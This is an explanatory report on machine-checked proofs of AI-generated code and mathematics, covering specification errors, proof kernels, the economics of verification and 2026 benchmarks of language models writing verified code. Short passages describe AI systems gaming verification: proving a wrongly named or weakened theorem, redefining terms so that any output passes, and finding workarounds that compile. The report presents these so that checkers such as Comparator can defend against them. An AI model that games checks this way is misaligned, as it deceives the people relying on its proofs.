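# Formal Verification of AI-Generated Code, Mathematics and Text, and Its Use by Non-Specialists

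## What a machine-checked proof is, and who counts as an ordinary user

Formal verification means proving by mathematical logic that a program or another object meets a precisely stated requirement, with a computer checking the proof. The object may be a compression library, a theorem in number theory or a chatbot's answer about a refund policy, as long as someone has written the requirement in a formal language. For most of its history, formal verification was a field for specialists, because writing a formal proof usually took more work than producing the thing it was about. AI systems now do much of that work. They also produce code and mathematics faster than people can read it, and a proof that a small program can check lets people rely on such output without trusting the system that produced it.

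People without training in formal methods seem likely to gain the most from machine-checked proofs, since they are the least able to inspect AI output themselves. Whether they do gain depends first on how much the check covers.

### The chain from intention to checker

A verified program starts with an intention, which is what a person wants the program to do. The specification states that intention in a formal language. The proof is an argument that the program meets the specification on every possible input, with each step following a fixed rule of logic. The checker is a separate program that reads the proof and accepts or rejects it.

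A machine can check that the proof is valid and that it connects this program to this specification. It cannot check that the specification matches what the person intended, because the intention exists only in that person's head. A specification error is a mistake or omission that makes the specification differ from what the person meant. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this danger specification risk and leave it to the human. *Lean*, their text, is a set of MIT lecture notes on the proof assistant of the same name, which is the one most used with AI systems. A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs that people or AI systems write in it.

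A program can easily meet its specification without doing what the user wanted. For example, someone may want a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest, so that [3, 1, 2, 1] becomes [1, 1, 2, 3]. The obvious specification is that the output is in order, which means that for any two positions in the output, the number at the earlier position is no greater than the number at the later one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list is useless, but there is a trivial and valid proof that it meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare.

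Adding "the output contains the same items as the input" fixes the specification, provided that "the same items" means each item appears the same number of times. The table lists some specifications of sorting and, for each, a program that meets it on the input [3, 1, 2, 1] without sorting the list correctly.

| Specification | A useless output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
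| The output is as long as the input | [3, 1, 2, 1] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| In order, and a number occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input | [1, 2, 3] |
| Every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | [3, 1, 2, 1] |
| In order, and every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | none |

These mistakes are common enough that teaching texts build lessons on them. *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, written for programmers by the engineering company LambdaClass, warns about a specification that mentions only length. *Case Study*, from the tutorial for F*, another verification language, deliberately starts with a specification that lets the program keep one copy of a repeated number and discard the rest. Course notes from the University of Maryland rule this out by comparing how many times each number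 appears in the input and the output. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of an online Lean course, asks for an ordered output that is a permutation of the input, which is equivalent.

For a list of plain numbers, exactly one output meets this last specification for each input. The specification doesn't limit running time, however, so a sort that takes a thousand years would still meet it. And if the program sorts customer records by age, two customers aged 40 may come out in either order, which may or may not matter to the person who asked for the program.

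Sorting is also one of the easiest tasks to specify. LambdaClass's guide explains a theorem from a real optimiser that, by the guide's count, has eleven parameters, five of them preconditions. Readers may also need to check the formal definitions of the terms in a theorem. For example, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, defines the derivative of a function to be 0 wherever the derivative does not exist. Freer and Subramanian point out that a theorem about derivatives can therefore appear to have no conditions, yet mean nothing useful at points that a mathematician would have excluded with a condition.

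In his talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), argues that programmers can get around the unfamiliar language by using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast, complicated one. He wrote three lines of code that apply a function to every item in a tree, then asked an AI system for a more efficient version and a proof that the two always agree. It returned about 70 lines. For sorting, the simple program could try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. This program would be too slow for real use, but any programmer can see what it does. The evidence is one demonstration by the tool's own designer, and the method doesn't help people who cannot read code.

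### Finding a proof and checking one

Insertion sort takes numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list already in order. There is a short proof that it works. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, builds the proof from two facts about a single insertion, which are that it leaves an ordered list in order and that it adds the new item without losing any others. The rest follows by induction. The method works for an empty list, and if it works for lists of some length, one more insertion makes it work for lists one item longer.

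The specification of sorting contains no hint of those two facts, so somebody had to think of them. Proofs in general are hard to find for this reason. Many steps are possible at each point, most don't lead to a proof, and no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof exists.

Checking a proof is mechanical. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so it checks a proof much as a compiler rejects text where a program needs a number. De Moura gives the example of defining "n is odd" in Lean as "there is a k such that n = 2k + 1". To prove that 3 is odd, one must supply a k. Lean accepts k = 1, since 2k + 1 is then 3, and rejects k = 2, which gives 5. The result is the same whether the 1 came from algebra, a lucky guess or a language model.

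The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. Freer and Subramanian count about 8,000 lines of C++ in Lean's official kernel. Programs that search for proofs, including AI models, run outside the kernel. Even if they contain bugs or produce deceptive proofs, the kernel should reject any bad proof. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. However, Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, cautions that no such architecture is automatically sound, and kernels have had bugs.

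Checking a proof takes far less effort than writing one. In March 2026 Mathlib held 266,437 theorems, and 772 people had contributed to it over years. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers, listed 33.7 minutes of processor time for the official kernel to re-check the library. The fastest checker on the site took 63 seconds.

### What one still has to trust

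The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the specification, the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, the model of the hardware and any stated assumptions. A sorting function with a valid proof can still produce incorrect output if the compiler mistranslates it.

Some of the assumptions are part of the logic. Lean's mathematics rests on three standard axioms, and a proof may add more. A proof may also contain "sorry", a placeholder for a gap to be filled later. It may also use compiled code instead of the kernel for a long calculation, which can be 10,000 times faster, according to Freer and Subramanian, but adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

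The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The everyday check is to look for two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor. These show that the kernel has accepted the proof, but they appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". A command that lists every axiom behind the theorem reveals this. A stricter check uses a tool called lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again and catches code that added a theorem to the file without having it checked.

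All of this still relies on one kernel. An independent checker is a separately written program that re-checks proofs the kernel has accepted. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete one for the current version of Lean. It could check all of Mathlib, ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel, and came with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs that they should reject. In slides published in June, Lean (2026) gave the reason for comparing kernels, which is that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. None of them would catch an error in the logic they all implement.

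A valid proof can also prove the wrong theorem. An AI system asked to prove that a function sorts might return a theorem named "sort_correct" that covers only the order of the output, or a file that redefines "in order" so that every list qualifies. The kernel would accept either. Statement comparison is an automatic check that the theorem proved is the one requested, with no added assumptions. With Lean's *Comparator*, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code can do no harm, and checks that the statement and every definition it uses match the trusted file. It then checks for forbidden axioms and replays the proof through the official kernel and, optionally, through an independent checker called nanoda.

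Comparator's documentation acknowledges that its check is not enough for tasks that leave part of the statement open, such as settling a conjecture by filling in "true" or "false". A solver can instead fill in the conjecture itself and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. These tasks need another reviewer, possibly a human. Comparator will also certify the empty-list program, as the kernel did, if the trusted file requires only that the output be "in order".

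The Lean Language Reference gives mixed guidance on how much of the ladder a person with an AI-written proof needs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which suggests that they need most of it, but it reserves Comparator for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". Freer and Subramanian argue that the same checks apply whether or not a language model intends to deceive anyone, because it will find workarounds that compile. Most of the checks also require the command line, and the ticks are the only one an untrained person would come across without looking for it.

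### Proof compared with testing

An interview with de Moura in The Peterman Post opens with a remark attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Each test runs the program on one input, and a list of ten 64-bit integers can take 2^640 different values, so it is impossible to test every list even at that short length. The induction above covers lists of every length.

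One test would have caught the empty-list program. Anyone who runs it on [3, 1, 2] and gets an empty list back knows something is wrong, whatever the proof established. Examples are a good way to expose specification errors, which proofs miss, and people need no training to read them. Specialists take a formal version of the same precaution. In a Software Foundations exercise on validating the specification, students relate two differently worded definitions of "sorted".

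Serious projects use both proof and testing. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has a Lean model of 1,700 lines with 5,700 lines of proofs. Freer and Subramanian report that this work uncovered four bugs that testing had missed. Customers run a separate program of 15,700 lines in Rust. Amazon runs 100 million tests every night to compare its answers with the model's, so the evidence that the product matches the proved model comes from testing.

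### Kinds of tool

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can express almost any mathematical statement and have a small kernel. Historically, they required the most work because a person had to guide the proof.

Automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus require less from the programmer, who writes conditions into the code stating what a function requires of its input and ensures about its output. The tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. For insertion sort, the solver would check whether inserting a number into an ordered list could ever leave the list out of order. If it can't, the condition holds. In the University of Maryland notes, Dafny proves without hints that the first item of an ordered list is no greater than any other, but it needs a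 few lines of hints to prove that every item is no greater than any later one.

Such tools are convenient, but they usually don't produce a proof that a small kernel can check, so users must also trust the solver and the translation into formulas. The proofs can also be fragile. De Moura wrote Z3, one of the leading SMT solvers, before he started Lean. According to the June slides from Lean, he made the change because minor edits to the code broke the proofs when people used Z3 to verify whole programs. He has an interest in favoring Lean, but he also knows Z3 better than almost anyone.

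A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and reports any that breaks the requirement, together with the steps that lead there. For example, it could run a sorting function on all 341 lists of up to four whole numbers from 0 to 3. This would show whether the function sorts those lists correctly, but not whether it sorts longer ones correctly. The method suits systems with many parts acting at once, where certain orderings of events cause errors. Veil, a tool built on Lean for protocols between networked computers, combines model checking with full proofs.

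The lightest form of verification is type checking, which most programmers already use. The compiler checks simple claims about a program, for instance that a function takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. LambdaClass writes that anyone who has written a type signature has in effect stated a small theorem. The empty-list program satisfies that list-to-list type, but Lean's types can express more. For example, a type can specify a list of exactly *n* numbers. A function that must return such a list cannot return an empty one, although it can still return *n* zeros. A type that also includes the ordering and the item counts is the full specification.

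### Ordinary users, direct and indirect

An ordinary user is anyone without training in formal methods. That covers three groups of people whose difficulties differ.

Professionals untrained in formal methods, who include most programmers and most mathematicians, have expert knowledge of what they want. But a mathematician who knows exactly what a theorem should mean may be unable to tell whether forty lines of Lean express it. Students are still learning the subject the specification is about. They may not notice that a sorting specification omits the "same items" requirement, because they have not yet thought about what sorting is. People who do not program can judge examples and plain sentences. They would immediately see that an empty output is wrong, but they cannot read a formal specification unless someone translates it, and then they have to trust the translation.

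People can use the checks directly, by reading or writing specifications or proofs with or without an AI system's help, or indirectly, by relying on a product that runs the checks out of sight. A programmer who reads the specification "in order, and every number as often as before", agrees with it, and asks an AI system for a function with a proof is a direct user. An accountant who clicks "sort" in a spreadsheet whose maker has verified the sorting code is an indirect user, and probably doesn't know the code was verified.

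Some cases fall in between. De Moura reports that casual users now have ChatGPT write Lean proofs for them. Someone who does this and checks only that Lean accepts the proof has a formal proof and counts as a direct user, but has skipped reading and confirming the formal specification, the one step that no machine can do. De Moura expects AI systems to become Lean's main users, with people working at a much higher level of abstraction, but he also holds that people must still read and confirm the specification. For direct users, both can be true only if untrained people can learn to read specifications. His talk offers no evidence on that beyond his view that reading formal mathematics is easier than writing it.

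With indirect use, someone at the company that makes the spreadsheet, rather than the accountant, has to decide what "sorted" means. The accountant then relies on that decision, including any mistake in it.

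## Why AI could spread formal verification, and what the argument assumes

In *Prediction*, a December 2025 blog post, Kleppmann argues that AI will turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into a normal part of software engineering. He expects proofs to become vastly cheaper because language models are learning to write them. He thinks AI-written code needs proofs because people otherwise have to review it by hand. He also thinks a model's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. If he is right on all three points, programmers could stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

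Kleppmann acknowledged that when he wrote, models still needed a specialist to guide them, and that full automation was an extrapolation. He suspects that once verification is fully automated, the limiting factor will be culture, because people will need to realise that formal methods have become practical.

### What a proof used to cost

His baseline is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of code and, at 220 working days a year, about half a day of work per line of code.

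The ratio of proof to code depends on which lines are counted. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, puts the main proofs at around 165,000 lines, which gives 19 to 1. The rest is frameworks, libraries and generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of code, and dividing the full proof by that smaller number gives 27 to 1. By either count, seL4 needed more proof per line of code than is usual in the field. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives 3 to 1 up to 10 to 1 as a common range.

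The 20 person-years also include work that nobody has to repeat. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) attributes 9 person-years to general tools, 11 to the seL4 proofs and about half a person-year to the formal models. It estimates that verifying a similar kernel would take 6 person-years.

### When verification pays

Kleppmann's explanation for why so few projects followed seL4 is economic: for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an essay from a company that carries out formal-methods projects for clients, describes the same break-even line from the seller's side. As an inequality, verification pays when

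*S* + *P* + *U* < *L*

where *S* is the cost of the specification, *P* the cost of the proof, *U* the cost of keeping both up to date as the program changes, and *L* the expected loss from the bugs that verification removes. Bugs that cheaper methods would have caught don't count towards *L*, and neither do bugs that the specification doesn't cover.

Here is an example with invented figures. A company plans to use an invoicing program for five years. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a billing error that costs €400,000, so the expected loss over five years is €200,000. A specification would cover three quarters of that, so *L* is €150,000. The specification costs €30,000 and the proof €400,000. Upkeep adds €80,000 for repairing the proof and €20,000 for revising the specification. The total is €530,000, which is more than *L*, so the company sensibly decides against verification.

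If AI systems wrote and repaired proofs for free, the only remaining cost would be the €50,000 for deciding and stating what the program should do. Verification would then be worth far more than it costs, but fairly modest changes to the other figures would reverse this result.

| Invented case | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the proof | €530,000 | €150,000 | No |
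| Proof and proof repair are free | €50,000 | €150,000 | Yes |
| Free proof, but agreeing on the specification costs €150,000 | €170,000 | €150,000 | No |
| Free proof, but customers bear four fifths of the loss | €50,000 | €30,000 | No |
| Free proof, but tests already catch 70 per cent of the errors | €50,000 | €45,000 | No |

AI may make specifications cheaper too. It also makes tests cheaper, which reduces *L*.

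By this measure seL4 looks like a good candidate. Its developers spent four months on the abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do, and 2.2 person-years on the kernel itself. If the proofs had taken no effort, verification would have added about a seventh to the development effort. That is probably an underestimate, because Klein and colleagues report that later verification work led to further changes in the specification.

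### Are proofs becoming cheap?

Donaldson's view is useful evidence because he had given up on formal methods. After twelve years in the field, he moved mainly to fuzzing (testing programs on random inputs) because formal methods would not scale. He now describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a general coding tool, can write complete proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) with better results than systems built for that purpose.

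*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes proof generation as a central bottleneck and as considerably harder for models than writing code. Even if each proof is cheap, the cost of running the model matters because one software project can require hundreds or thousands of separate proofs.

Keeping proofs up to date may matter more than writing the first one, since most software keeps changing. Donaldson quotes a 1979 critique by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be any easier than verifying the original. Experience from the seL4 project partly supports them. One new feature took about a person-year to re-verify, and small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Donaldson sees growing evidence that AI systems are good at repairing proofs, and if they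 can do it largely unaided, the 1979 argument is much weaker. He is less hopeful about fully automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has.

People still have to read the specification, and that takes almost as much work as before. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes 986,391 lines of Lean that formalize 24 papers in economics and computation, four of them only partly. The code compiles, and an AI-based audit found that it covers the papers' statements correctly. The project had not yet had someone who can read Lean confirm that the statements match the papers, a step it calls the expensive part. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which is otherwise very optimistic about the economics, makes a similar distinction between the cost of producing proofs, which AI has reduced, and the cost of trusting them, which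 AI has not changed by itself.

### Does AI-written code need proofs?

The volume of AI-written code is one problem, and another is that the code looks right even when it is wrong (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). The journalist Metz adds in The New York Times in autumn 2026 that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, which raises the expected loss from each bug. He reports that startups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify software with Lean.

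All this supports a weaker claim than Kleppmann's, that some check, not necessarily a proof, needs to keep pace with AI. Donaldson changed fields because fuzzing found real bugs in programs with millions of lines, and developers fixed them. Galois found it hard to recommend a proof to clients who had barely tested their software, since writing more tests would help more for the same money.

### What does the checker reject?

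Kleppmann is right that a sound checker makes it safe to let a model generate proofs that may be wrong. But he also describes the checker as a small, verified program, which is only partly true of Lean's kernel and not true of most automated verifiers. Donaldson cites a case in which random testing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, though he is not fully convinced that bugs in such tools do much harm in practice.

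Specification errors are the larger gap, and experts miss them too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for a function that finds the items two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output list satisfied it because it didn't require the output to include every shared item. An automated method exposed the mistake by checking whether the specification rejected deliberately altered outputs.

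Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to the specification, and that reading one takes expertise. He suggests that AI systems could translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), the best model produced a faithful specification for 77.8 per cent of programming problems. Calling the risk manageable seems optimistic when the user cannot read the specifications and so cannot tell which ones are wrong.

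### Mathematics, code and text compared

A specification helps the person relying on it if people agree on it, it is shorter than the thing it describes, and that person can read it. Mathematics meets these three conditions best, and most text meets them poorly.

| What is checked | Is there an agreed specification? | Is it shorter? | Can the person who needs the guarantee read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
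| A mathematical proof | Usually, the theorem | Usually far shorter | In ordinary notation yes, in Lean only with training |
| A compiler, parser, microkernel or cryptographic library | Often | Usually | Specialists can |
| A web browser or word processor | No | Unknown | Nothing complete to read |
| An answer based on written rules | Sometimes, the rules | Often longer than one answer | In plain words yes, in logic no |
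| A summary, essay or piece of advice | No | Unknown | Nothing complete to read |

A mathematician who wants a theorem formalised usually starts from a complete statement. Lahiri points out that a request for software, by contrast, is inherently incomplete. "Remove duplicates" could mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or into [1, 3, 4] by dropping every number that occurs twice. Both readings are reasonable, and only the user knows which one they meant.

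Even good specifications of code can be long. In CompCert, the formal definitions of the programming languages involved take about 4,000 lines, compared with 6,000 for the compiler. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to verify software that runs language models. He chose it partly because the specification is unusually clean. The next token, or piece of text, is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding tokens.

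With text, a customer might ask a chatbot whether she can return a coat. The answer may be one sentence, while the returns policy runs to several pages, so the specification is longer than the text being checked. The extra length is acceptable because the company can formalise the policy once and use it for every customer. She can read the policy in plain words, but she has to trust the company's translation into logic. A good summary has no comparable policy. A formal check could confirm single features, such as that every number in the summary also appears in the original, but not that the summary is fair.

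### Most software has no agreed specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* makes the fullest case for this objection. It grew out of a talk from late 2024, about a year before Kleppmann's post. It distinguishes software that is expensive to verify from software that is impossible to verify. With enough money, people could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, because they already know how to build a verified compiler. But nobody knows how to verify a web browser, however much money is spent, because nobody has a formal definition of one.

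The PDF document format proved hard to specify formally, even though it has a well-maintained published standard. Users blame the reader program when a file doesn't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not tell whether most of the files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do. Galois expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then struggle to go further.

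The usual reply is to specify less. Rust's compiler, for example, checks that a program written in the safe part of the language makes no memory errors, but doesn't check what else the program does. Lahiri suggests starting with tests that settle the most ambiguous points of a request, and writing full specifications only where the need for reliability justifies the effort. He also cites 3DGen, an AI system that turned written standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats, but parsers were already among the cases Galois considers easy.

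Partial specifications are a good but incomplete reply, and they are particularly useful for ordinary users. "No memory errors" means the same thing for every program, so specialists can define it once and everyone else can benefit without reading the definition. But a program with no memory errors can still send the wrong invoice, so somebody still has to read the code or test it, which is the work Kleppmann hoped to eliminate.

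### Whoever pays may not bear the loss

Kleppmann raises this objection himself. He calls bugs a negative externality, because their cost falls on users, not on the developer who could prevent them. Galois heard much the same on sales calls. Many developers had "priced in" their bugs, even some who build high-assurance systems. One such company believed that reliability did not affect its sales.

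Kleppmann replies that proofs used to be too expensive even for a developer who bore the whole loss, so a lower price should help regardless. It will help only where the developer's share of the loss exceeds the remaining cost, and in the invented example a one-fifth share is too small. Galois instead looks for benefits that go to whoever pays. The company that was indifferent to reliability cared a great deal about compliance testing, because it could not sell its product without that testing and its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand. A law that made developers liable for bugs would also increase their share of the loss.

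These are one company's impressions from its sales calls, so they can't show how common the attitude is, but they do count against Kleppmann's prediction about culture. Galois mostly rejects the theory that engineers avoid formal methods out of ignorance or conservatism, because the engineers it meets weigh costs and benefits fairly rationally. If Galois is right, some of what looks like cultural resistance is a correct judgement that verification still isn't worthwhile.

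### The world outside the program

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, stresses the gaps between a specification, the program and the reality people care about. The seL4 kernel provides an example. Klein and colleagues proved that information flows between programs running on it only where a stated policy allows. But none of their formal models includes time, so the theorem gives very little assurance about what one program can learn from how long another's work takes. The models also cover little of the behaviour of caches, the small, fast memories inside a processor. The researchers acknowledge known leaks that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that devices cannot access memory directly and that the operator has switched off most of the signals devices use to interrupt the processor.

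They reply that the theorem still rules out whole classes of attack, and that reviewers can use its written assumptions to decide where to look for the rest. Engineers can then test those assumptions separately, which is an advantage over software whose assumptions nobody has written down.

The reply depends on people reading the assumptions. Galois worked from a page of 30 or 40 caveats for its proofs about a cryptographic library at Amazon, and each caveat makes sense only to someone who already understands the library. Galois says such caveats disappear as each group explains the result to a less technical one, until the client's publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Indirect users would probably hear only the announcement.

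## Benchmarks: how often AI models write code that can be proved correct

Kleppmann's prediction depends on models being able to write correct proofs without a specialist guiding them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can score. The best models solve nearly all the tasks in some benchmarks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote code and a proof that Lean accepted for 95.0 per cent of 423 tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 22.5 per cent of the same tasks, though with far fewer attempts at each.

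All 423 tasks came with a formal specification. An ordinary user doesn't have one.

### Three tasks

| Task | What the model gets | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | Specification and code | Proof |
| Code and proof | Specification | Code and proof |
| Everything from words | A request in ordinary language | Specification, code and proof |

Proof-only tasks usually start from a verified program with its proof hints removed. DafnyBench, for example, has 782 such programs in Dafny. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that when the model also writes the code, it can choose code that is easy to prove, and the specification becomes the only statement of what the program is for.

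Only "everything from words" starts with what an ordinary user can provide. Someone who wants duplicates removed from a mailing list can describe the task in a sentence but couldn't write it as a formula. In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) consider a formal specification plus a description in words the most realistic case, but they have in mind a developer who can state exactly what the code should do.

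A model's score on the whole task can't be worked out from its scores on the separate steps. Suppose a model writes a good specification for 80 per cent of requests and, given a good specification, proves its code 90 per cent of the time. Its success rate on the whole task may not be 72 per cent, the product of the two, because it has to prove its code against its own specification. That specification may be harder to meet than the benchmark's, or easier because it leaves something out. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, make this objection to most earlier benchmarks.

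### Results in 2026

The 95.0 per cent score depended as much on the working conditions as on the model. Under roughly the 2025 conditions (five tries, no reasoning before answering, no search of Mathlib), GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent, hardly more than GPT-5. With reasoning, a search tool and a record of its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within fifty. Its score on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers rose from 19.4 per cent after ten calls to 87.1 per cent after fifty. Weaker models gained less. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, reached 57.0 per cent after fifty calls.

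*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a similar effect on 100 proof tasks from VeriSoftBench, a collection drawn from existing Lean projects. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 in one coding tool and 67 in another. Several combinations of model and tool solved all 100, so this subset can no longer be used to rank them.

Larger projects are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects modelled on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent solves a project only if it writes every function and proves every specification, since each unproved specification leaves room for a bug. The best agent solved 27 projects. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, even when the code was supplied. On these, the agents tended to attack each specification separately instead of first building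 up shared lemmas. They sometimes replaced an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, which the rules allow, though the simpler program may be slower.

### The 2025 baselines

Shefer and colleagues at JetBrains Research tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming exercises, including *rolling_max*. They used the automated verifiers Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for part of Python).

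The specification requires an output as long as the input, in which each number is the largest input number up to that position. For example, [3, 1, 4, 2] must become [3, 3, 4, 4]. The code goes through the list and keeps a running maximum. To prove something about a loop, Verus needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The model proposed the invariant that the running maximum is the largest of the numbers read so far and that every output so far is correct.

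Verus rejected this with a "mismatched types" error because it expected "int" and found "usize". In Verus, "int" is a whole number of any size, for use in specifications, and "usize" is a machine number of limited size, for use in code. The model had used its loop counter, a "usize", where the specification language needed an "int". The test program passes such errors back to the model, which gets up to five rounds of repair. Replacing "pos" with "pos as int" would fix this error, but Shefer and colleagues found that the model seldom managed to do so.

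Once the types are correct, Verus can check the logic. The invariant holds at the start, before the loop reads any numbers, because the output is empty. It still holds after each pass. For example, after the loop reads 3 and 1, the output is [3, 3], and reading 4 raises the maximum to 4 and makes the output [3, 3, 4]. At the end of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification. If the solver can confirm all three points, Verus accepts the program. The researchers then checked that the model had not altered the original code or specification.

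The model was given more to start with in some tests than in others. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved in at least one of five runs.

| What the model got | Dafny (132 problems) | Nagini (106) | Verus (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and code | 86 | 66 | 45 |
| Code and formal definitions of key terms | 79 | 54 | 31 |
| Specification | 86 | 63 | 36 |
| Specification and description in words | 82 | 63 | 40 |
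| Description and formal definitions of key terms | 61 | 42 | 24 |
| Description | 29 | 15 | 15 |

In Dafny, the model scored no lower when it had to write the code as well as the proof, but its score fell by about two thirds when it had to write the specification. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the model's specification had to imply the researchers' own.

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a far larger collection for the code-and-proof task, which they call vericoding (*A benchmark for vericoding*). It has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They ran nine models and reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

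Those rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model reached 67.5 per cent in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean (both GPT-5). Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean came last because models had learnt it mainly from mathematics. Adding a natural-language description to the formal specification did not improve success rates. On DafnyBench's proof-only tasks, the best single score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent.

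### How well models write specifications

A verifier cannot check whether a specification matches what the user wanted, so a benchmark of specification writing needs another standard. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used test cases in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They collected 110 Dafny programs, averaging about 23 lines, each with a comment in ordinary language and a few tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, running side by side, had to supply the preconditions (what a function requires of its input), the postconditions (what it guarantees about its output) and the proof hints. The models succeeded on 47.3 per cent of the programs at the first attempt and on 98.2 per cent within eight attempts.

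Dafny doesn't run these tests. It tries to prove the expected answer from the specification alone, without looking at the code, so a specification that guarantees too little fails. One program searches a list for a value and returns a position where it occurs, or -1 if it is absent. Claude wrote two postconditions in one attempt:

- If the result is -1, the value is not in the list.
- If the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position.

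The code meets both conditions, but so would a result of -7. A test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 and expects position 1, counting from 0. Dafny cannot prove that the result is 1, because the specification does not rule out -7. The correct specification also requires the result to be at least -1 and less than the length of the list.

In another attempt, Claude wrote a specification that also required the result to be the *first* position where the value occurs. The code does return the first position, but the comment required only some position where the value occurs. To catch this kind of error, the researchers wrote tests that should fail, such as one asserting that a search for 3 must return 0. If Dafny can prove that assertion, the specification is too strong.

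Faria and colleagues found that 106 of the 110 specifications were logically equivalent to expert solutions. The other four matched the code but not the comment, and Claude corrected them after the researchers added tests that should fail. The researchers also built the method into a code editor, which seven master's students tried in a usability study.

This is good news for ordinary users, who can often give examples. But the models were given finished, correct code, and people who knew Dafny had chosen the tests. If the code had contained a mistake that no test covered, the models might well have copied it into the specification.

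Qian and colleagues removed the finished code. Their VeriCodeBench has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python, and the model works from a request in words and a function header. It must then prove its code against its own specification. For each task the researchers listed *M* requirements that a good specification has to cover. The coverage score is

*A* = (number of requirements covered) / *M*

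A required guarantee is covered if the model's specification implies it. For preconditions, the required condition must imply the model's, because a model could otherwise make the proof easy by excluding most inputs. For example, if a function should accept any non-empty list and the model writes "the list has exactly one item", that precondition gets no credit.

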